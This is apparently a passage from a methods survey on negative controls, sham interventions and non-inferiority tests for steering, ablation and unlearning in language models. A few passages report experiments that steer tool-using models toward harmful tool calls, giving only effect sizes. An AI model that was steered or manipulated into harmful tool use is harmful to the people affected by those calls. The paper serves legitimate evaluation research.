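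Steering papers may use sham interventions more often than near control sets. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) calls a random direction of the same length "the standard evidence" that a steering effect is specific to its concept. It gives no count to support this, and Goyal and Daumé's study of over-refusal is a counterexample. Other papers do fit the description, including *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), which compared its vectors with five random ones of equal length. The main effect varied little with the choice of random vector, from 4.84 to 5.06 on the paper's standardised scale.

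Sham interventions can be hard to find in a paper. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers a model by rotating its activations within a plane, and also tests planes built from one or two random directions. Rotating within these random planes is a sham intervention, but the tests appear in an appendix under the heading "Ablation Study", so a search of abstracts for "negative control" would miss them.

Papers that include a sham may still differ widely in how hard their tests are to pass. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from excessive agreement with the user and compared the real vector with 320 random directions and 320 "sign-randomised" ones. The real vector is the average difference between paired examples. A sign-randomised vector comes from the same differences, but a coin flip decides whether to reverse each one. Luo and colleagues adjusted every vector's strength so that all disturbed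 unrelated text by about the same amount.

None of the random directions matched the real vector's effect, but four of the sign-randomised ones exceeded it, enough to fail the strict significance threshold Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. This can happen because the paired differences share a direction, so adding them with random signs often gives a vector along the same line, forwards or backwards. About a quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a similarity above 0.5, so they were partly copies of the real intervention, while the random directions had almost nothing in common with it. A survey that recorded only whether an evaluation included a sham control would treat the two tests as equivalent.

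### Ablation and circuits

Random components are a familiar comparison in ablation work. Yavuz used random neurons as a control for every result, drawing them once per question. One of the two experiments also had a stricter control, using neurons that were highly active but had little estimated effect on the answer. This tests whether removing any highly active neurons would do the same damage.

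Research on circuits has concentrated on tests of necessity and sufficiency. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) endorses earlier advice to test both, because showing that a circuit can produce a behaviour doesn't show that the model needs it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) finds that papers support their circuits with measures such as faithfulness and completeness, which assess how well the circuit accounts for the behaviour under study. A paper can report all of these measures without including the tests on other tasks that Li and Subramani ran.

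### Two audits of interpretability papers

Both of these 2026 papers include an audit of published interpretability work. These audits are the closest thing to a systematic count, but they measured how papers justify and word their claims, not whether the papers used negative controls.

Lin and Liu examined whether papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, replacing a component's activation shows that the component caused a behaviour only if the replacement didn't also activate another pathway. One coder reviewed ten papers, chosen by hand to represent several research methods. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them partially. None fully tested whether an assumption was false, though three did a partial check. Five used a measure such as faithfulness as evidence of cause without stating the assumptions that would justify this,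 and three more did so in part.

Two coders then rated 30 papers independently and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a measure as a substitute for stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they were unlikely to find a section on assumptions even if a paper had one. Finding none in 30 papers therefore adds little to the result from the ten papers.

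Agreement between the coders was modest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 across the four questions and was lowest for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Another coder rated the same 30 papers, and on that question kappa between the new ratings and the earlier agreed ones was 0.08. Lin and Liu say that their audit doesn't estimate how common the problem is across the field.

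Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, using a three-level scale. At the lowest level, a signal inside the model predicts refusal. At the middle level, changing the signal changes how often the model refuses. At the highest level, changing the signal would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered. A claim had a gap if its wording implied a higher level than the method could support. For instance, calling a set of components "the circuit" after an intervention suggests that no other set would work.

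Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap. Without the cases that depended only on conventional phrasing, the figure was 47.0%. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original ratings with human oversight. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models rate all the claims from the same instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 for the level of the method, which met the standard of 0.6 they had set in advance, and 0.56 for the level of the claim, which did not.

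The range of 47 to 54% understates the uncertainty. The share of claims with a gap was 34.4% when DeepSeek V3 rated them and 65.6% when Mistral Large did. With the fixed instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9%, also below that range. Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating the gap rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable, because the audit's ratings took wording at face value and ignored hedges such as "may".

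Neither audit's results can be used to calculate how often papers include negative controls. A paper stating that removing five heads lowered accuracy on addition by 40 points has no gap between its wording and its evidence, even if nobody tested another task or removed five random heads. Another paper might compare its heads with a thousand random sets and still be counted as having a gap because it calls them "the circuit".

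### What a proper count would need

A count would have to start with a sampling frame, a defined list of papers to draw from. The list could include every paper at certain conferences in a given year that changes a network's weights or activations and reports the effect. Researchers could then draw papers at random within each kind of intervention. Joshi and colleagues' sample of 50 papers and Lin and Liu's sample of ten were not random, so their percentages don't generalize to the field. If half of all papers used a near control set, a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and a sample of 100 about 10. Separate estimates for unlearning, editing, steering and ablation, each with the 10-point margin, would take around 400 papers.

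Coders would need to read the full text and appendices and record what each paper did, regardless of the terms it used, because terminology in this field is unreliable. For example, MuEdit uses "specificity" for efficacy, and *Angular Steering* calls its sham an ablation study. Two people should rate every paper independently, after practising on papers outside the sample until their ratings agree. They would probably disagree most about the boundary between near and far, so they would need rules for cases like an MMLU average that mixes far subjects with near ones such as virology.

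Near control sets, far control sets and shams each need a separate code. With a single code for "has a control", Goyal and Daumé's study, which had near and far sets but no sham, would count the same as a steering paper that had only a random direction. Another code should record whether each control could have failed, because otherwise Huang's unusable arithmetic task would count as a working control set. For shams, coders should also record the number of random draws and what the sham matched, such as the vector's length or the amount of disruption to unrelated text. Some combinations of intervention and control would need a "not applicable" code, particularly in unlearning, where it is less clear what a sham would be.

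## Proposed standards for control sets

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided for themselves which controls to run and how much damage was acceptable. Several papers from 2026 turn these decisions into rules with fixed thresholds. Each rule guards against a particular mistake but has a drawback, usually that it requires extra testing or rejects some harmless interventions.

### Six properties of an intervention

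Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, proposes measuring six properties of any intervention on a model's activations.

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reachability | How close the output comes to the intended one |
| Signed reversal | Whether the opposite intervention restores the original behaviour |
| Dose response | Whether the effect grows steadily with strength |
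| Feedback controllability | Whether adjusting the strength alone can hit several different targets |
| Off-target preservation | How much the output changes on unrelated prompts |
| Held-out reuse | Whether the intervention still works on new prompts |

Only off-target preservation is a negative control, and none of the six requires a sham intervention. But the protocol has two useful reporting rules. Researchers must measure preservation at the same intervention strength as the effect, so they can't show the effect at a high strength and the lack of damage at a low one. They must also list any property they didn't measure as "not evaluated".

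Zhang measured preservation as the KL divergence on 32 MMLU prompts, with a limit of 0.001 applied both to the average and to each prompt. Interventions on multiple-choice answers exceeded the limit more than a hundredfold on average. Only interventions on refusal passed, and only with one of three methods for choosing where to intervene. With that method, four of eight runs passed on the average and two passed on every prompt. However, no refusal intervention came close enough to its target to count as reaching it, so no intervention tested met both requirements.

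The every-prompt rule prevents an average from hiding one badly affected prompt. However, an otherwise precise intervention can fail because of a single unusual prompt, and this becomes more likely as researchers add prompts.

### Rejecting cases that a sham can move

The rule in *Prune to Probe* concerns shams. The method tries to save computation by stopping a reasoning model once it has settled on an answer. It briefly switches off selected neurons and measures the stop score, which is how far the model's preference for ending its reasoning exceeds its preference for the best alternative. Two shams switch off the same number of random neurons in the same layers. If *h* is the original stop score, *h*ᵀ the score with the selected neurons off, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ the scores with the shams, the model stops early only if

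*h*ᵀ − max(*h*₁, *h*₂) ≥ 6 and max(|*h*₁ − *h*|, |*h*₂ − *h*|) ≤ 0.75.

Suppose the original score is −10, the targeted intervention raises it to 2, and the two shams raise it to −5 and −9. The targeted intervention beats the better sham by 7, which satisfies the first condition. But one sham moved the score by 5, so the case fails the second condition because it is too sensitive to any disturbance.

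The limit of 0.75 was too loose for the smaller of two models, Qwen3-1.7B. On 128 new problems, the method used the neuron test to stop the model early 39 times, and three of those stops replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In those three, the targeted effect was large (8.4 to 9.4) and the shams moved the score by only 0.47 to 0.56. A limit of 0.4375 would have rejected all three, but it would also have reduced the number of processing steps saved per problem from 530 to 352. Because this limit was based on results already seen, the paper then tested it on 256 new problems. All 54 early stops gave the right answer.

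### Shams of matched size

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) steered models that can use software tools, for example to filter job applicants. One set of vectors was meant to increase harmful tool calls. The controls moved the activations at the same layer by the same distance, but in other directions. Three were random, one used scrambled labels, and one replaced the label "harmful tool call" with "any tool call". The table gives changes in percentage points, with accuracy on harmless tool tasks as the control set.

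| Direction | Harmful calls, Qwen3.5-9B | Harmless tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | Harmful calls, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless tasks, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | +76.5 | −2.8 | +19.7 | −1.2 |
| Three random | 0 to +0.1 | −10.8 to −19.4 | −10.3 to −15.2 | −0.2 to +0.1 |
| Scrambled labels | 0 | −16.0 | −27.5 | −2.1 |
| "Any tool call" | +72.5 | −2.5 | +22.2 | −1.2 |

On Llama, the real vector added 20 points to the rate of harmful calls, while the random directions reduced it by 10 to 15. Subtracting the random effect would overstate the real vector's effect as 30 to 35 points. The rule in *Prune to Probe* would reject the case because random directions also change the outcome. The safest course is to report both effects without subtracting.

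The "any tool call" direction had about the same effect as the real one, and in all three smaller models the two pointed almost the same way (cosine similarity above 0.99). Every request used to build them was harmful, so the data could hardly be used to separate a tendency to make harmful calls from a tendency to make any calls at all. Random directions would not have revealed this problem. At least one sham intervention should therefore match the real one in everything except the property the claim is about.

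Matching sham vectors to the real vector's size can bias the comparison, because that size may have been chosen to limit the real vector's side effects. Bonás and colleagues chose the real vector's strength so that accuracy on a small set of harmless tasks fell by at most five points, then used the same strength for the sham vectors without applying that limit to them. The large losses from random directions in Qwen therefore don't show that the real vector does unusually little damage.

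Scrambled labels can also produce a sham direction that has a strong effect by chance. On Llama-3.1-70B, a single scrambled direction increased harmful calls by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the vector under test. Luo and colleagues found that scrambled directions often stay close to the real one, and they recommend publishing the similarity between each scrambled direction and the real one. Computing it takes one line of algebra on stored activations and no further model runs.

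### Freezing the intervention before the test

A rule in *How Far Can You Steer?* prevents researchers from tuning an intervention until it passes. The paper chose the layer for each steering vector from its effect on the target behaviour alone. It then chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the lower confidence limit for the change on each of three protected benchmarks within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. It froze these settings before testing them on new questions, and settings that failed could not be replaced.

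There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. A setting passed if the steering effect persisted and all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limit on the new questions.

| Budget | Settings with any steering | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The proposed standard places a considerable burden on researchers, who need two sets of questions for every benchmark and must report failures they could have fixed with another round of tuning. The paper also acknowledges that some failures at the 1-point budget may result from having too few questions.

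With the settings frozen at the 3-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems that the rule did not cover. The three protected benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) are all multiple choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

The drop in GSM8K score was statistically significant by itself in only 14 of the 56 conditions. Each condition used 64 questions, so a 10-point loss is six or seven more wrong answers, which chance could easily produce. Someone who tested just one of the other 42 conditions could truthfully have reported no significant loss of mathematical ability.

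A significance test looks for evidence against the assumption of no difference. A nonsignificant result can occur because an intervention is harmless, or because a harmful one was tested on too few questions. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate the risk of accepting an update that lowers performance by 20 points when the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that accepts the update unless the loss is significantly larger than the tolerance will accept it 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence of a loss smaller than the tolerance will accept it less than 0.1% of the time.

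The first rule also rewards poor testing, because using fewer questions increases the standard error and makes the rule easier to pass, whereas the second rule becomes harder to pass with fewer questions.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Medical researchers use the second rule to test whether a cheaper or gentler treatment is acceptably close to the standard one. They call this a non-inferiority trial, and the FDA's guidance on assay sensitivity concerns trials of this kind. The researchers first choose a margin *ε*, the largest loss that would not matter in practice. If *D* is the measured change and SE its standard error, the new treatment passes a one-sided 5% test when

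*D* − 1.645 × SE > −*ε*.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The protocol set a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference in the main outcome was 0.1 points, and the result passed because its 90% confidence interval, from −3.8 to +3.9, was within that margin.

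Equivalence is a stricter claim because it rules out a meaningful change in either direction. According to *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), it requires two one-sided tests, which means checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −*ε* and +*ε*. Non-inferiority suits a control such as accuracy, where an improvement does no harm, while equivalence suits outcomes where neither direction is better, such as the political leaning of a steered model's answers.

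The same formula works for a targeted intervention, with the unmodified model as the standard treatment. In one PRISM experiment, a vector that reduced harmful tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B also changed the results of 47 out of 914 harmless tasks. It turned 12 failures into successes and 35 successes into failures, a net loss of 2.5 points. If *g* is the number of results gained, *l* the number lost and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error is

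√[*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*] / *n*,

or 0.75 points here. The lower limit is therefore about −3.7 points. The vector passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2.

Researchers have to fix the margin in advance because the verdict depends on it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a 2-point margin for accuracy before its main comparison and kept it for later ones. It notes that US regulators require non-inferiority trials to fix their margins in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that a margin tied to a practical requirement is easier to defend than a round number.

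Choosing an equivalence margin after the results are known can affect which comparisons pass. In PRISM, Bonás and colleagues tested whether two ways of building a vector had equivalent effects, using a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were known. All five comparisons passed, but one had an interval that reached −5.5 and would have failed with a margin of 5. The paper discloses this and labels the analysis exploratory.

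A margin doesn't help if the control can't fail, as with Huang's arithmetic task. Losses within the margin can also add up. If ten successive edits may each lower the score by 2 points, the last model could score 20 points below the first without failing a test. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every version with a fixed original or limiting the total loss across the series.

### How many questions a control needs

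Start with a control on which the edited model never fails. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, then has the upper limit

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²),

where *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 20 trials, as in the robot experiments, the limit is 3.84/23.84, or 16%. It takes about 380 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%. For nine control skills, that would mean 3,420 attempts, compared with the 180 that Wang and colleagues ran for each edited robot policy. Similarly, if all 32 of Zhang's off-target prompts had passed, up to 11% of similar prompts might still have failed.

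The count should include only trials that the intervention could have affected. On multiple-choice questions, *Prune to Probe* recorded no harm among 1,019 answers that the model would have got right anyway. A one-sided exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.29% on the harm rate. But the method stopped the model early on only 114 of those answers, and for them the limit is 2.59%. The second limit is the relevant one for judging how risky an early stop is.

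Accuracy tests usually contain some questions that the model gets wrong anyway, so the useful quantity is the difference between the two models on the same questions. An edit adds 1 to the total for each answer it corrects, subtracts 1 for each answer it spoils, and adds 0 for the rest. If a share *q* of the questions changes and the gains and losses balance, the standard error of the difference is √(*q*/*n*). When the observed difference is exactly zero, the edit passes if

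*n* > 1.645² × *q*/*ε*².

With 10% of answers changing and a 2-point margin, this gives 2.706 × 0.1/0.0004, or about 680 questions. But a harmless edit will show a small loss about half the time by chance. For such an edit to pass 80% of the time, the test needs about 1,550 questions, found by replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842. The table shows how these numbers depend on the share of answers that change and on the true loss, with a 2-point margin throughout.

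| Answers that change | Enough if the observed difference is zero | 80% chance of passing, no true loss | 80% chance of passing, true loss of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 340 | 770 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 680 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 1,350 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

Large general benchmarks can meet most of these requirements, but many near control sets can't. Ko and colleagues had 105 harmless questions close to the biology target. If 10% of answers changed, an unchanged score on a set that size would still be consistent with a true loss of about 5 points. Bonás and colleagues checked their 5-point limit on 86 harmless tasks, where even an unchanged score would have been consistent with a true loss of 5.6 points. Their rule didn't account for uncertainty in the measured loss.

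These calculations also show why a 1-point budget is hard to meet. *How Far Can You Steer?* used up to 1,500 new questions per benchmark. If steering changed 10% of the answers, the lower limit would be about 1.3 points below the measured result, so a harmless vector would usually fail.

All of these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. Ten rephrasings of one question don't provide ten times the evidence. PRISM collected 800 responses under each condition, but they came from 40 scenarios in 19 groups of related scenarios, so Bonás and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that this method is also unreliable with very few groups.

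### Correcting for many controls without hiding the worst

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for running many significance tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes sense when each significant result is a claimed discovery, but it makes harm easier to miss when a significant result indicates harm.

Suppose that an edit lowers one of nine control scores by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The one-sided p-value is 0.015, which is significant for a single test but not after correction for nine scores, when the threshold is 0.0056. PRISM reports an increase in harmful behaviour that lost significance in this way. When Bonás and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards harmful calls without the usual instruction to refuse unethical requests, such calls rose by 8 to 9 points, but the intervals included zero after correction for 174 comparisons. It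 is reasonable not to claim that the vector works in this setting, but the corrected result would be a poor reason to call the vector safe.

Zhang, Wu and Qian avoid this problem by requiring a candidate model to pass a non-inferiority test on every control, each at the full 5% level. If the candidate's true performance on one control has fallen by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Adding other controls can't raise that probability, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.

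In a simulation with 512 examples per control, one control had lost slightly more than its tolerance. With 32 controls and a Bonferroni correction, the rule that rejects a model only for significant harm accepted the model 99.7% of the time, up from 92.7% with a single control. The rule requiring every control to pass accepted it 2.6% of the time.

Requiring an edit to pass every control separately takes larger samples. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of nine independent controls, it has a 13% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all nine to 80% would take about 3,300 questions per control instead of 1,550. Averaging the nine scores would need far less data, but it could hide the loss of a whole skill.

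A requirement can be impossible to meet when there are too few test examples. Zhang, Wu and Qian also tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits, allowing a new network to score up to 3 points worse than the old one on each digit. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and used a statistical bound that makes no assumption about how the scores vary. At the 5% level, with so few images, that bound allows for an error of about 41 points. A new network therefore had to beat the old one by 38 points on every digit, which was impossible because the old one already averaged 95%. Every candidate failed, including some that were slightly more accurate on average.

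Anyone who proposes a standard for control sets should first show that a good intervention can pass it. Luo and colleagues did this for their standard, which requires a steering vector to beat three families of shams both on average and near the low end of its effects. Vectors that steered text from English to French passed in both models. Without that result, the failure of their vector for reducing excessive agreement would have been harder to interpret.

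### Who should choose the control set

A method's developer has an incentive to choose controls far from the target, and a critic has an incentive to search for failures. Neither choice shows how the intervention will affect the model's users. For unlearning, the person requesting the removal is best placed to say what the target includes, while users know which other abilities they depend on. Someone other than the developer could then write the questions. Users should also help set the margin, since *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends a smaller one for anyone to whom a mistake would be especially harmful.

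Keeping the questions hidden from the developer would prevent some of the problems in earlier experiments. Ko and colleagues' repaired models had trained on 100 of the 161 questions in one near control set, and Goyal and Daumé used the same small set of harmful requests to build and test their vectors. Luo and colleagues took an easier precaution by sealing part of their own data before the experiment and leaving it unopened. This guards against tuning on the test data, but readers have to trust the researchers not to open it.

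A control set should keep some whole subjects and answer formats hidden from the developer, as well as the individual questions. At the 3-point budget in *How Far Can You Steer?*, 44 of 55 frozen settings kept all three protected benchmarks within the limit on new questions, while mathematics fell by 10 points. Hidden questions from only those three benchmarks would have given mostly reassuring results and missed the drop in mathematics.

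The definition of the target shouldn't be secret, however, because a developer who doesn't know whether general virology should be preserved can't design a method to protect it. The fairest arrangement is probably to publish the definition and some sample questions, hide the rest until the test is over, and then release everything. Others could then check for wrong answer keys, or for "harmless" questions that depend on the removed information. But released questions can't serve as a hidden test again, so specialists would have to keep writing new ones.

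Developers can learn about even a hidden set if they can submit as many versions as they like and see which ones pass. In another of Zhang, Wu and Qian's simulations, all 100 candidate models had lost slightly more than the tolerance allowed. Each had at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake, but at least one passed in 97.5% of the trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The correction is sound here because each extra test gives a harmful model another chance to pass. Developers can also avoid needing it by choosing one version on their own data and submitting it once.
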